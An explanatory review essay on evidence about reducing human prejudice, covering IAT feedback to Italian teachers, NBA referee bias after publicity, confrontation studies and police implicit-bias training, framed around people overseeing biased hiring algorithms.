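# Can awareness and structured decisions reduce human prejudice? The evidence and what it means for oversight of biased algorithms

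## What does it mean to reduce prejudice, and how is it measured?

Prejudice is a negative attitude towards people because of the group they belong to. Psychologists and economists have studied it systematically since at least the 1950s, and many employers, universities and police forces now run programmes meant to keep it out of their decisions. These organisations also increasingly let software make a first recommendation and have staff check it, so the question of how to reduce people's prejudice is now connected to the question of how people should oversee biased algorithms.

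Suppose a recruiter has 200 applicants for one job, half with native names and half with immigrant names. Software has ranked them all, and the recruiter can follow the ranking or depart from it when choosing 20 people to interview. The software may rank immigrants below equally qualified natives because it learned from past hiring decisions. The recruiter may also prefer natives, or may have no preference and trust the ranking. If few immigrants are interviewed, we cannot tell from the list of names alone whether the software, the recruiter or both were at fault. It is also possible that neither was, because fewer immigrants may have held a licence that the job requires.

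### Attitudes, beliefs and treatment

The recruiter's case shows the difference between several things that people often confuse in everyday speech. A *stereotype* is a generalised belief about what members of a group are like. Alesina, Carlana and colleagues point out in *Revealing Stereotypes* that such beliefs make information quick and easy to process, which helps explain why busy people rely on them. *Discrimination* means treating comparable people differently because of their group. A *disparity* is a difference in outcomes between groups, which may or may not be due to discrimination. For example, the missing licence would produce a disparity even if the recruiter treated everyone fairly. *Implicit bias* is an automatic association with a group that a person may not endorse or even notice.

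People can discriminate without disliking anyone. Economists call it taste-based discrimination when a decision-maker would rather not deal with a group, and statistical discrimination when the decision-maker uses a group's average to guess something unknown about an individual. *Different Market, Same Treatment?* (Devos, Lippens and colleagues, 2026) suggests that landlords, who cannot see whether an applicant will pay the rent, may go by signs of social background. Even if a landlord's belief about the average is correct, a reliable tenant from a poor family can lose the flat because of it.

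American employment law gives little weight to the difference in motive. *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) explains that both kinds of discrimination typically involve treating individuals differently by race, sex or another protected characteristic, which the Civil Rights Act forbids. But the motive matters to anyone trying to reduce discrimination. Warmer feelings towards poor families will probably not change a landlord's guess about whether they will pay the rent on time, whereas a record of past payments might.

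### What an intervention can change

A training course or a new procedure may change what people feel or believe about a group (their attitudes) or what they automatically connect with it (their associations). It may change single judgements, such as the score a recruiter gives one application. Or it may change outcomes for the people judged, such as who gets the interview, the job or the pass mark.

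Most research on reducing prejudice measures attitudes rather than behaviour. In *Prejudice Reduction*, Paluck, Porat and colleagues (2021) reviewed 418 experiments from 2007 to 2019 and found that two-thirds of the outcomes were survey measures of attitudes or beliefs, while only 7% were behavioural. They define prejudice broadly, to include thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A narrower definition that covers only attitudes is useful because it leaves open whether changing attitudes also changes behaviour.

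Changing one measure of prejudice may not change the others. In 34 of the experiments, researchers measured both automatic associations and openly stated attitudes, and the effects on the two were uncorrelated (r = 0.02, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Interventions that shifted people's associations more did not, on average, shift their stated attitudes more. Only two experiments measured behaviour alongside automatic associations, too few to tell whether those change together. Paluck and colleagues also describe several experiments in real settings where people began to behave differently towards another group although their attitudes did not change. Nobody knows whether the new behaviour would have lasted.

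More mundane obstacles can stop a better judgement from changing the outcome. Suppose a course leads a recruiter to rate an applicant called Fatima more highly, moving her from 45th place to 28th. The judgement has improved, but the firm interviews only 20 people, so she still doesn't get an interview. If she had risen to 18th, she would have got one, but the interview panel might never have taken the course. Conversely, if the firm had interviewed 50 people, Fatima would have got an interview at 45th place without anyone changing their opinion of her.

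### The Implicit Association Test

People who are asked about their prejudices tend to give polite answers. The Implicit Association Test (IAT), which the psychologist Anthony Greenwald and two colleagues introduced in 1998, gets round this by timing people while they sort words or pictures. Alesina and colleagues built a version for Italian teachers out of names such as Francesca and Fatima and adjectives such as "smart" and "lazy". In the standard sequence that Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, set out, a test with those words would run like this:

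- Block 1 (20 trials): the teacher presses a left-hand key for native names and a right-hand key for immigrant names.
- Block 2 (20 trials): the teacher presses left for good adjectives and right for bad ones.
- Blocks 3 and 4 (20 and 40 trials): names and adjectives now appear in turn. Native names share the left key with good adjectives, and immigrant names share the right key with bad ones.
- Block 5 (20 trials): names only, with the sides switched.
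- Blocks 6 and 7 (20 and 40 trials): names and adjectives appear in turn again, but immigrant names now share a key with good adjectives and native names with bad ones.

Half the teachers would do the two pairings in the opposite order. A teacher who associates immigrants with bad qualities should be slower when "immigrant" and "good" share a key. The score, D, is essentially the difference in average response time between the two pairings, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of that person's response times, which measures how much they vary. In an invented example, a teacher who averages 850 milliseconds on one pairing and 700 on the other, with an SD of 300, scores 150/300 = 0.5. By convention, a score below 0.15 counts as no bias, from 0.15 up to 0.35 as "slight", from 0.35 up to 0.65 as "moderate", and 0.65 or above as "strong".

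Such a score reveals less about a person than the labels imply. Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021), in *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, recommend reading "implicit" as "indirectly measured", since an indirect measure doesn't purely reflect an unconscious process. The test is also noisy. When the same people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.50, which Greenwald and colleagues accept is too low to diagnose anyone from one sitting. They compare it with blood pressure, which researchers measure several times before relying on the figure. In one dataset, averaging eight tests per person over two years raised reliability to 0.89.

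Cummins and Hussey calculated how uncertain one person's score is. In the race version of the test, a score of 0.35, officially "moderate" bias, is compatible with anything from 0.02 to 0.68, or from practically no bias to strong bias. Someone who scores zero could have a moderate bias in either direction. Averages over hundreds of people are much less noisy, so the test can still be used to compare groups. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for schemes that tell individuals their own result, as Alesina and colleagues did with teachers.

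Researchers have long disagreed sharply about whether IAT scores predict what people do. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), a meta-analysis by the test's developers, pooled results from 122 research reports and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behaviour, judgements and physiological reactions. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation in these responses that IAT scores account for, about 7.5%. Direct questions about attitudes predicted the responses better on average, with a correlation of 0.361, but did less well on socially sensitive topics, where people guard their answers.

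Critics who pooled the studies using different rules got lower figures. *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* argues that scores explain at most small fractions of the variation in discriminatory behaviour in laboratory conditions. *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* reports an average correlation of 0.079 between the IAT and 250 outcomes, which is well under 1% of the variation. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, reviewed two decades of work and concluded that the test adds negligible predictive power to asking people directly.

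The developers answer that a weak relation can still do serious harm if it affects many people, or the same person repeatedly. Hiring is a plausible example. In *Automatic Associations and Discrimination in Hiring*, Rooth gave the IAT to Swedish recruiters whose replies to job applications were already on record. Recruiters whose negative association with Arab-Muslim men was one standard deviation stronger were five percentage points less likely to invite such an applicant. That is a large difference where most applications fail anyway.

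*On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes* (Axt, Connor and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarial collaboration, a study that the two opposing camps designed together. It involved 2,114 White Americans and a set of established laboratory tasks. Self-report explained about 45% of the variation in discriminatory behaviour, and indirect measures such as the IAT explained about 2.5% more. These figures come from statistical models that correct for measurement error. The researchers still disagree about whether 2.5% is a lot, but they agree that the next step is to study organisations where people must answer for their decisions.

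Even a reliable correlation between IAT scores and behaviour would not show that implicit bias causes the behaviour. Fuller, in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, takes a fairly favourable view of the evidence but notes that it does not establish this causal link. If there is no such link, lowering people's scores would not change their decisions. Lower IAT scores after a course are therefore, so far, very little evidence about whom its graduates will hire.

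### Applications that differ only in name

Economists and sociologists mostly observe directly how people are treated instead of measuring attitudes. In a matched-application study, or correspondence experiment, researchers send employers or landlords fictitious applications that are equivalent except for a signal of group membership, usually the name, and count the replies.

Kline and colleagues ran one of the largest such experiments, sending more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the biggest American employers. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one application in each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. The researchers varied age, sex and other details at random so that these would even out between the two groups. Employers contacted applicants with Black names 2.1 percentage points less often. This gap equals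 9% of the Black contact rate, which implies contact rates of roughly 23% for Black names and 25% for white names. A fifth of the firms accounted for 46% of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

To compare studies, researchers often divide the share of positive replies in the disadvantaged group by the share in the comparison group. Devos and colleagues call this the positive response ratio, and 1 means equal treatment. The American figures give about 0.92. Devos and colleagues pooled 2,928 such results from 2000 to 2024 and found that racial and ethnic discrimination was about 15% stronger in hiring than in renting, while discrimination by social origin was about 43% stronger in renting. They suggest that distaste matters more in hiring, because people at work spend their days together, and that landlords are influenced more by guesses about whether a tenant will pay. The pattern fits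 this explanation but doesn't prove it, because researchers can't tell from an unanswered application why nobody replied.

The method has other limitations. It measures only the first reply, and a name may suggest social class as well as ethnicity. Any one recruiter also sees only a handful of the applications, so the results describe firms or whole markets much better than they describe individual recruiters.

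### Blind and non-blind marks

In schools there is another way to get at treatment, because pupils often receive two marks for similar work: one from a teacher who knows them, and one from an examiner who sees no name. If teachers mark fairly, the difference between the two should be about the same for every group. Alesina and colleagues express a teacher's bias against immigrants as

(non-blind mark − blind mark, for natives) − (non-blind mark − blind mark, for immigrants).

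Here is the sum with invented averages, both marks being on the same ten-point scale:

| | Teacher's mark (non-blind) | Anonymous test (blind) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natives | 7.4 | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| Immigrants | 6.3 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

The result is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The disparity in teachers' marks is 1.1 points, but 0.8 of it also appears in the anonymous test, where the examiner could not identify the students. Only the remaining 0.3 could be due to discrimination by the teacher.

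The gap is only possible evidence of bias, because the teacher's mark and the test score may not measure the same thing. Teachers may give credit for speaking well in class or for good conduct, which a written test doesn't measure. In the real Italian data, teachers gave immigrant pupils marks about 0.1 points lower than natives with the same test results, and the gap was three times as large among able pupils as among weak ones. Alesina and colleagues strengthened the case for bias using the IAT. Teachers with stronger negative associations gave lower marks to high-performing immigrants, while natives' marks were unrelated to the teacher's IAT score. Something other than bias could still explain part of the gap. The formula is also unreliable for an individual teacher, who has so few immigrant pupils that a couple of unusual ones can change the average substantially.

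### Experiments and the size of effects

All these measures can show that a gap exists. To find out whether a remedy narrows it, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns people to receive the remedy or not. Without random assignment, a firm might compare recruiters who volunteered for a course with those who didn't, and the volunteers were probably fairer to begin with. A field experiment uses random assignment in a real setting, with actual marks or job vacancies at stake. Such experiments are rare. Paluck and colleagues never found more than four in a single year.

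Studies measure outcomes on different scales, such as a ten-point mark or a questionnaire, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations (SDs) by dividing the change by the spread of the outcome. The average effect in the review by Paluck and colleagues was 0.36 SD. On a scale of warmth towards Black people from 0 to 100, where Americans' answers have an SD of about 21, that would move someone from 40 to about 48. This average is almost certainly too high. The effect was 0.61 SD in the smallest studies but only 0.19 SD, or about four points of warmth, in the largest, most likely because small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. For comparison, Americans' warmth towards gay people rose by 1.09 SD between 1984 and 2016.

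Effects of the same size in standard deviations can differ in importance. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation on a warmth scale may make no practical difference to anyone, while the same shift in school marks could move many pupils from failing to passing.

### Changing the person or changing the procedure

Remedies follow two strategies. *Debiasing the person* means trying to change what a decision-maker knows, feels or does, through information, training or reflection. *Structuring the decision* means changing the procedure, for example by hiding names, fixing the criteria before anyone opens an application, or limiting how far a recruiter may depart from them. A recruiter who cannot see a name may be just as prejudiced but have less opportunity to act on it. Kline and colleagues observed much smaller racial gaps at firms with more centralised recruiting, which hints that procedure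 matters, although such firms may differ in other ways.

Both strategies also apply to the recruiter with the ranked list. *Human oversight* means that a person can review, change or reject an automated recommendation, and some laws now require it. An *override* is a human decision that differs from the recommendation. Oversight is supposed to catch a *biased algorithm*, an automated system whose recommendations favour members of one group over comparable members of another. It can fail because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, or because of the overseer's own prejudice.

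Suppose the 100 natives and 100 immigrants are equally qualified, and the software puts 12 natives and 8 immigrants in its top 20. A recruiter with automation bias invites exactly those people, so the gap of four remains. A prejudiced recruiter replaces two of the immigrants with natives, which widens the gap to eight. A recruiter who spots the problem replaces two of the natives with immigrants, which leaves ten of each. The last two recruiters made the same number of overrides, so an employer who only counts overrides could not tell them apart.

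## Does learning about a bias change what people decide?

The recruiter who replaced two immigrants with natives may believe that she chose the best people. If so, the simplest remedy is to tell her about her bias and let her correct it. Many organisations already rely on this approach. Alesina and colleagues note that Harvard encourages everyone on a hiring committee to take an IAT, and that Peru's education ministry has included one in a programme for all teachers.

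### What people need in order to correct themselves

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out the conditions for undoing a bias in one's own judgement. People must notice the bias, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their judgement to adjust it by that amount.

Suppose the recruiter scores applications out of 100 and, without realising it, marks immigrants five points too low. Someone tells her that she is biased but not by how much. If she adds two points to every immigrant's score, she still marks them three points too low. If she adds ten, natives end up five points behind equally good immigrants. If she wrongly believes that she has been too generous to immigrants, she will take points off and increase the penalty.

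Wilson and Brekke found similarly mixed results in the research of their time. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), they report that awareness removed the bias in some studies, while in others people corrected too little, corrected too much or did not change at all. A later review, *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, reduces the conditions for correcting bias to motivation, awareness and the ability to control one's response.

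Noticing one's own bias is hard because people tend to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this the *bias blind spot* in 2002, after finding that people rated themselves as less prone to a range of biases than the average American. When Alesina and colleagues asked a group of Italian teachers who had just taken the IAT to guess their result, 80% guessed a milder category of bias than the test gave them. A single IAT score is too noisy to prove that any one teacher guessed wrong, but the teachers' average score was 0.70, well into the "strong" range, so as a group they probably did underestimate their associations.

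People who notice a bias may still choose a remedy that doesn't work. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022) described a task in which people admit applicants to a fictional honour society and tend to favour the good-looking ones. They asked 902 people which of six remedies would reduce this favouritism. The remedies included a short lesson on confirmation bias, a four-second delay before each decision and a reward for accuracy. They then tested all six on 6,292 other people. Two worked, and fewer than 1% of the original 902 had picked exactly those two.

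*A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment* (Roy, Jaeger and colleagues, 2024) invited social scientists to submit short interventions for the same task. It tested 30 on more than 20,000 people, and only four reduced discrimination. The best ones mostly gave people a concrete way to keep their attention on the qualifications. The contest rules forbade any mention of physical attractiveness, so no entry could tell people which bias to avoid. But the results suggest that people's limited ability to adjust for a bias is an obstacle, and that showing them how to adjust helps.

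### Telling teachers their own results

The strongest evidence that awareness can change real decisions comes from Italian middle schools. In the autumn of 2016, Alesina and colleagues began surveying maths and literature teachers in 102 schools in five northern cities. They presented the survey as a study of how pupils choose a high school and did not mention immigration, so that strong views on it would not affect who took part. Each teacher took two IATs about immigrants, one with boys' names and one with girls'.

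The experiment used the 65 schools, with 533 teachers, that finished the survey before grading at the end of January. The researchers offered all these teachers their IAT results by email, and more than 80% accepted. They randomly chose which schools would get the email just before grading and which would get it up to two weeks afterwards. Because teachers in both groups had taken the test, any difference in the January grades they gave should come from seeing the result rather than from taking the test.

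The timing mattered because teachers have considerable freedom to round January grades up or down. The grade is normally the average of a pupil's marks so far, on a scale from 3 to 10 with 6 as the pass mark. A pupil who averages 5.5 can therefore pass or fail depending on the teacher's impression.

In the schools that got the email late, immigrants' grades were 0.70 points below natives'. Some of that gap will have reflected real differences in performance. In the schools that got it early, the gap was 0.35 points smaller (0.27 SD), or about half the size. Teachers there gave immigrants about 0.2 points more and natives about 0.15 points less. The early email lowered immigrants' chance of failing by about six percentage points, from 22% in the late-email schools, and did not change natives' chance. These figures cover all teachers offered the email. Among those who accepted it, the email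 narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.45 points.

The grades came from administrative records, and teachers did not know the researchers could see them, so they were probably not changing their grading to look good to the researchers. The drop in natives' grades is less statistically certain than the rise in immigrants' grades. Alesina and colleagues think natives' grades fell because teachers grade pupils relative to their classmates and because the IAT itself compares the two groups.

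Teachers who had said that immigrants should have equal access to jobs narrowed the gap by about 0.53 points, while the others did not detectably change. Alesina and colleagues suggest that the first group learned more from the email because their result clashed with their stated views. Or they may have been more willing to correct themselves, which is Wilson and Brekke's second condition. Whether the change lasted is unknown, because by mid-February the other schools also had their results, which left no comparison group.

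### Did the teachers overcorrect?

Alesina and colleagues explain that the 0.35-point correction in Italian teachers' January grades cannot be compared with the measured bias of 0.097 points, which comes from June grades. They could check the June grades against an anonymous national test. Pupils take no such test in January, so nobody knows how biased the January grades were or whether the correction was too large.

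Teachers also grade more leniently in June. In January, when failing is only a warning, 21% of pupils fail maths, literature or both, compared with 2% in June, when failing can mean repeating the year. If nearly everyone gets at least a 6 in June, a prejudiced teacher can do little to lower a weak pupil's grade. The January penalty for immigrants was therefore probably larger than 0.097.

To make the comparison fairer, the researchers converted each January grade into the June grade that pupils from the same group with that January grade typically receive. This reduced the estimated effect of the email to 0.23 points, or 0.18 SD, which is still more than twice the measured bias. However, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.09 to 0.36, so the teachers may have corrected by about the right amount or by far too much.

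Alesina and colleagues warn of overcorrection. A teacher can have negative associations with immigrants and still mark them fairly. If an email tells her that she has a "strong" association, she may start raising immigrants' grades and so discriminate against natives. Her IAT score cannot prevent this, because it doesn't measure how many points, if any, she has been withholding. In Wilson and Brekke's terms, she learns the likely direction of her bias but not its size.

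### A general warning or a personal result?

Giving people their own IAT result takes more effort than sending a general message about bias, so it matters whether it works better. Alesina and colleagues compared the two in an online experiment in early 2021, with 179 teachers from 74 schools. One group received an email about implicit bias in general and the harm it can do to pupils. The other received the same text plus their own IAT result. About three weeks later, each teacher marked ten short answers, four under immigrant names and six under native ones. The researchers assigned the names at random and knew how good each answer was.

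On average the personal result made no detectable difference to the gap between immigrants and natives. But it had opposite effects on different teachers. The estimates imply the following gaps in marks for answers of equal quality, where a plus sign means that immigrants got more than natives:

| Teacher's IAT score | General message only | General message and own result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no association) | +0.42 | −0.16 |
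| 0.5 (moderate) | +0.21 | +0.05 |
| 1 (strong) | −0.01 | +0.26 |

When teachers with strong negative associations learned their own result, they raised immigrants' marks relative to natives'. Teachers whose result showed no association lowered immigrants' relative marks, perhaps because the result reassured them. The response was concentrated among teachers who had expected a better result. But 94% of those with moderate or strong associations had expected a better result, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of surprise from the effect of a bad score.

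Alesina and colleagues take this as a reason to consider personal feedback when the aim is to correct the strongest biases. The table gives some reason for caution. If fairness means equal marks for equal answers, the teachers with the strongest biases were about fair after the general message alone, and the personal result pushed them into favouring immigrants. But the margins of error are wide, and every teacher received some message, so we do not know how any of them would have marked without one. Unlike the teachers in the first experiment, these teachers also knew that researchers would see their marks.

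False reassurance is a more serious risk in practice. Individual scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) are so imprecise that some teachers with strong associations will be told by email that they have none.

A message can also give specific information about bias without describing the recipient's own. In *Reducing discrimination in the field*, Boring and Philippe (2021) emailed university students before they rated their teachers. Some students received only a reminder not to discriminate. Others received the same reminder along with information about how earlier students, especially men, had discriminated against female teachers. The reminder alone had no significant effect on ratings. Adding the information appeared to reduce the gender gap, mainly because male students changed how they rated women.

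In laboratory tasks, too, people correct mainly the bias that someone has named. *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (Axt, Casola and Nosek, 2019) reports seven studies with more than 7,000 people, again using applications to an honour society. Applicants differed in attractiveness and in whether they belonged to the participant's own group. Asking participants to avoid one of these biases reduced it slightly (r = 0.095, or roughly 0.19 SD) and left the other almost unchanged. A recruiter who has just heard about discrimination against immigrants will probably be no fairer to older applicants.

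### Referees in the public eye

News coverage can also make people aware of a bias. In May 2007, the *New York Times* reported on its front page a study of referees in the US National Basketball Association (NBA) by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers. They had found that players received more fouls when the three referees were of a different race from their own. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2014) examined whether this bias changed after the coverage.

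Their method tests whether the difference in fouls between black and white players changes with the race of the referees. It does not depend on which group commits more fouls, which varies with the positions they play. In the 2003–2006 seasons, white players were called for 0.73 more fouls per 48 minutes than black players when none of the referees was white, and 0.44 more when all three were. Without bias, those two numbers should be about equal, as they were in 2007–2010 (0.48 and 0.47).

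The main analysis also adjusts for the habits of individual players and referees. It estimates the bias at 0.18 extra fouls per 48 minutes in 1991–2002, about 4% of the average, and at 0.23 in 2003–2006. The 2003–2006 seasons came after those in the original study but before the publicity, so the second estimate makes it less likely that the original finding was a fluke or that the bias was fading anyway. In 2007–2010 the estimate was practically zero.

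The fall from 0.23 to zero is statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than the usual 5%. The later estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a remaining bias of up to 0.17 fouls, nearly as much as the original study found.

Pope and colleagues then looked for the cause. Of 66 regular referees, 11 left or cut back sharply, but those 11 had been no more biased than their colleagues, and the 12 newcomers were no less biased. The share of games with racially mixed crews did not rise after 2007. League administrators said by telephone that they had not discussed the study with referees or changed their training or incentives. The 2014 working paper therefore concludes that individual referees most likely changed how they made decisions after learning about the bias.

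The 2018 *Management Science* version of *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias* is more cautious. It allows that referees may have responded to pressure from the league, or that players may have adjusted to the news. For example, a player who expects harsher treatment from a certain crew might defend less aggressively, which would change the foul count without making any referee fairer. The article compares the result to a Hawthorne effect, in which people behave differently because they know someone is watching.

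All the referees were exposed to the publicity at once, so there is no untreated group to compare them with. Fouls also became less frequent for black and white players alike, under every mix of referees. In July 2007 the press reported that the FBI was investigating an NBA referee, Tim Donaghy, over betting on games, which brought a different kind of scrutiny to the profession. A before-and-after study can establish that the bias faded at about the time of the publicity, and can make some explanations unlikely, but it cannot establish that the publicity was the cause, or whether referees were responding to learning about the bias or to knowing that others were watching for it.

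The difference matters to employers because a private email is much easier to arrange than front-page news. The Italian teachers provide some evidence that private feedback can be enough. They received their results in confidence and did not know that anyone would check their grades, but they still changed how they graded.

### Confronting people about a biased response

People often learn about their bias when someone objects to something they said. Wood, Persson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Confronting Prejudice Reduce Intergroup Bias?*, pooled 91 results from 36 separate samples in which researchers had confronted some participants and not others. On average, confrontation reduced bias by 0.54 standard deviations (Hedges' g, which corrects for small samples), a larger effect than most remedies for prejudice achieve.

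Most of the experiments used a similar task. Participants saw a photograph of a Black man with a sentence such as "This person can be found behind bars" and said who he might be. "Criminal" counted as a stereotyped answer and "bartender" did not. An experimenter, a chat partner or a computer then pointed out the stereotyped answers, and the researchers counted how many remained in a second round. By then the participants knew which mistake to avoid and had just had a chance to practise.

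Confrontation had a medium-to-large effect on using or endorsing stereotypes, and a small-to-medium effect on behaviour and on people's stated intentions to watch their own bias. It had no reliable effect on prejudiced beliefs. The behaviour measures also included people's own reports of having avoided biased conduct. The average of 0.54 mostly reflects stereotyped answers in a repeated task, so it is weak evidence of whom a recruiter would hire.

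The results also varied widely. Wood and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.27, a slight backfire, and 1.34, a very large improvement. More precise studies tended to find smaller effects. The median sample had 87 people, most samples consisted of students, and all but one came from the United States. Only six studies measured the outcome after a delay. In one of the few field experiments, Munger (2016) had Twitter accounts reprimand users who had posted racist slurs. Users posted fewer slurs for some weeks if the account appeared to belong to a white person, but the effect had disappeared after two months.

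### Defensiveness and messages that make bias seem normal

One objection to all these methods is that people will reject the message that they are biased. People who receive an unwelcome IAT result often question the test. Wood and colleagues discuss a theory that confronting people about bias works only if they accept that the confrontation is justified. In this theory, people who accept it feel guilty, brood on the episode and take more care next time. There is decent evidence for the guilt and the brooding, but researchers have not yet directly tested whether acceptance is necessary.

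Defensiveness does not generally seem to cancel the effect. Confrontation by a computer still reduced bias on average, although people often bristle at such feedback. In Italy, teachers with stronger negative associations were as willing to receive their results as other teachers. The wording of the emails may have helped, though Alesina and colleagues did not try a blunter version. Teachers read that the test reveals attitudes, not behaviour, and that such attitudes may come from the surrounding culture.

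People may become more defensive in front of an audience. In the studies Wood and colleagues reviewed, public confrontations had no reliable effect, although the difference between public and private confrontations was not significant. This does not necessarily conflict with the referee study, because someone rebuked in front of others can save face by arguing back, while a referee who knows that economists are counting his fouls gains nothing by arguing.

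The other objection is that a message can make bias seem normal. The general email to the Italian teachers stated that "we all have biases". This is meant to be disarming, but a teacher could conclude that bias is normal and not worth resisting. The worry is plausible, because people express less prejudice when they believe that others disapprove of it. The online experiment cannot test this, since both groups of teachers read the same sentence. In the study by Boring and Philippe, students learned that others before them had discriminated, and the gap in ratings still seems to have narrowed. The messages to the teachers and the students also said that they should not let bias affect their judgement, and it would be unwise to leave that part out.

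### Which kinds of awareness worked

The evidence is most consistent for *specific* information. Students responded to facts about bias in ratings of women but not to a bare reminder, and participants in the honour society task corrected little beyond the bias they had been asked to avoid. *Personal* information has narrower support. In the Italian schools, it worked better than no information, but it worked better than a general message only in influencing teachers with strong associations, some of whom may have overcorrected.

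Telling people about their bias may work better when the information is *timely*. The Italian teachers received their emails when they were about to round their grades, and most confrontation studies measured the result within minutes. A one-day course months before a hiring round lacks this advantage. But none of these studies randomly varied the time between learning about a bias and making a decision, so the importance of timing remains an inference. The case for *publicly watched* decisions rests only on the evidence from referees.

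None of these methods told people how far their own past decisions had favoured one group over comparable members of another, which Wilson and Brekke's conditions require them to know. The IAT emails reported associations rather than decisions, the newspapers reported on referees as a whole, and the students read about other students. An estimate for a teacher with three immigrant pupils would be mostly noise. A recruiter who has scored thousands of applications could get a fairly reliable one if her employer kept the scores and had an independent measure of the applicants' quality.

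## Does bias training change behaviour, and does the change last?

Few employers can give staff a reliable estimate of their own bias, so most employers that want to reduce prejudice train their staff instead. American organisations spend about 8 billion dollars a year on diversity training, according to an estimate cited in *The impact of diversity training on workplace behavior* (Zirn and Wißhak, 2025). Police forces have adopted it especially quickly. In a CBS News survey described in *The Impacts of Implicit Bias Awareness Training in the NYPD* (Worden, McLean and colleagues, 2020), 105 of 109 American departments trained their officers in implicit bias, and 61 had started within the previous five years.

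### What a course contains

*The nature and validity of implicit bias training for health care providers* (Hagiwara, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 77 studies of courses for health care staff and students. The courses lasted just under six hours on average and ranged from 34 minutes to about 50 hours. More than half took place on a single day. Three-quarters combined lectures with exercises, and about half dealt with race or ethnicity.

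The Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights organisation, runs a fairly typical day-long workshop for police. Two trainers lead discussions about how officers' identity and culture shape their view of the world. In the last part, they teach ways to manage bias, such as deliberately thinking about it during an encounter or looking for what is individual about a person.

Courses like this rely on a series of steps. A recruiter learns that people can favour natives without meaning to, becomes more concerned about it, remembers to use a technique from the course when she reads applications, and so invites different people. Any step can fail. Suppose that of 100 recruiters who take a course, 80 understand it, 40 become more concerned, 20 remember to use a technique, and 10 make better decisions because of it. The average improvement across all 100 is then only a tenth of the improvement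 among those 10, so researchers would need a large sample to detect it.

Hagiwara and colleagues found that two-thirds of the studies did not specify whether the training targeted prejudice, stereotypes or both. The distinction matters in medicine because doctors with stronger implicit prejudice tend to communicate less well with patients, but reviews have found little evidence that they recommend different treatment. A course that reduced this prejudice might therefore improve how doctors talk to patients without changing the treatment they recommend.

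### Knowledge, concern and the use of strategies

*A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training* (Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues, 2016) pooled 260 samples and found that training had an average effect of 0.38 SD. The effects were largest on what participants thought of the course and what they learned from it, and smaller on their attitudes and behaviour. Participants retained the knowledge, but the changes in their attitudes faded.

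Lai and Lisnek (2023), in *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers' Beliefs*, surveyed 3,764 officers before the Anti-Defamation League's workshop, immediately afterwards and a month later. Immediately afterwards, the officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it and intended to do more to counter it. A month later they still knew more, but the workshop had not durably increased their concern or their use of strategies to counter bias.

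These answers are the officers' own reports, and people who have just taken a course may exaggerate how much of it they apply. This is less of a problem here than it would be if the results were good, because exaggeration would have made the course look better. However, officers who had learned about bias could also have judged their own conduct more strictly, which would have made the course look worse. Washington University in St. Louis' *Commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers' behavior, study finds* reports that the Anti-Defamation League helped to fund the research and that Lai considers the workshop one of the best available, so hostility to the course is unlikely to explain the result.

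The New York City Police Department (NYPD) began training its 36,000 officers in 2018 with a course called Fair and Impartial Policing. To measure its immediate effects, Worden and colleagues surveyed officers before the course on some days and after it on others. The course moderately improved officers' knowledge but had fairly small effects on their attitudes. Most officers already regarded discrimination as a social problem and wanted to act without bias, so their attitudes had limited room to improve.

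The larger drop was between what officers intended to do and what they later reported doing. On the day of the course, nearly half rated their likelihood of using all five of its strategies at 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale. When the researchers followed up 2 to 13 months later, 42% said they had not tried to apply the training in the past month, 31% said they had sometimes tried to use the strategies, and 27% said they had done so frequently.

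### Police enforcement in New York

The researchers could also examine what officers did, because the NYPD agreed to train its units in a random order. *Implicit Bias Training for Police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) analysed this rollout, which covered 14,471 officers between May 2018 and April 2019. In such a *stepped-wedge* trial, every unit eventually takes the course, and researchers compare units that have taken it with those still waiting. If racial disparities narrowed only in the trained units, the course would be the likely reason.

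The researchers used police records of stops, frisks, searches, arrests, summonses and uses of force to estimate whether training changed the likelihood that each kind of action involved a Black or Hispanic person rather than a white one. None of the effects was statistically significant at the 5% level. The analysis also allowed for different effects among officers more motivated to act without prejudice, but these were not significant either.

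Two versions of the abstract of *Implicit bias training for police* (Worden, Najdowski and colleagues, 2024) describe the training's effect on behaviour differently. The version in the University at Albany's repository reports "no evidence" of an effect, while the published version mentions "isolated and weak evidence". Both contain the same sentence saying that no effect was significant, so the difference seems to be one of emphasis. Six kinds of action and two minority groups give at least 12 estimates. Even if the course did nothing, about one of the 12 would be expected to pass a looser test at the 10% level by chance. A single favourable estimate would therefore be a poor reason to expect the course to work elsewhere.

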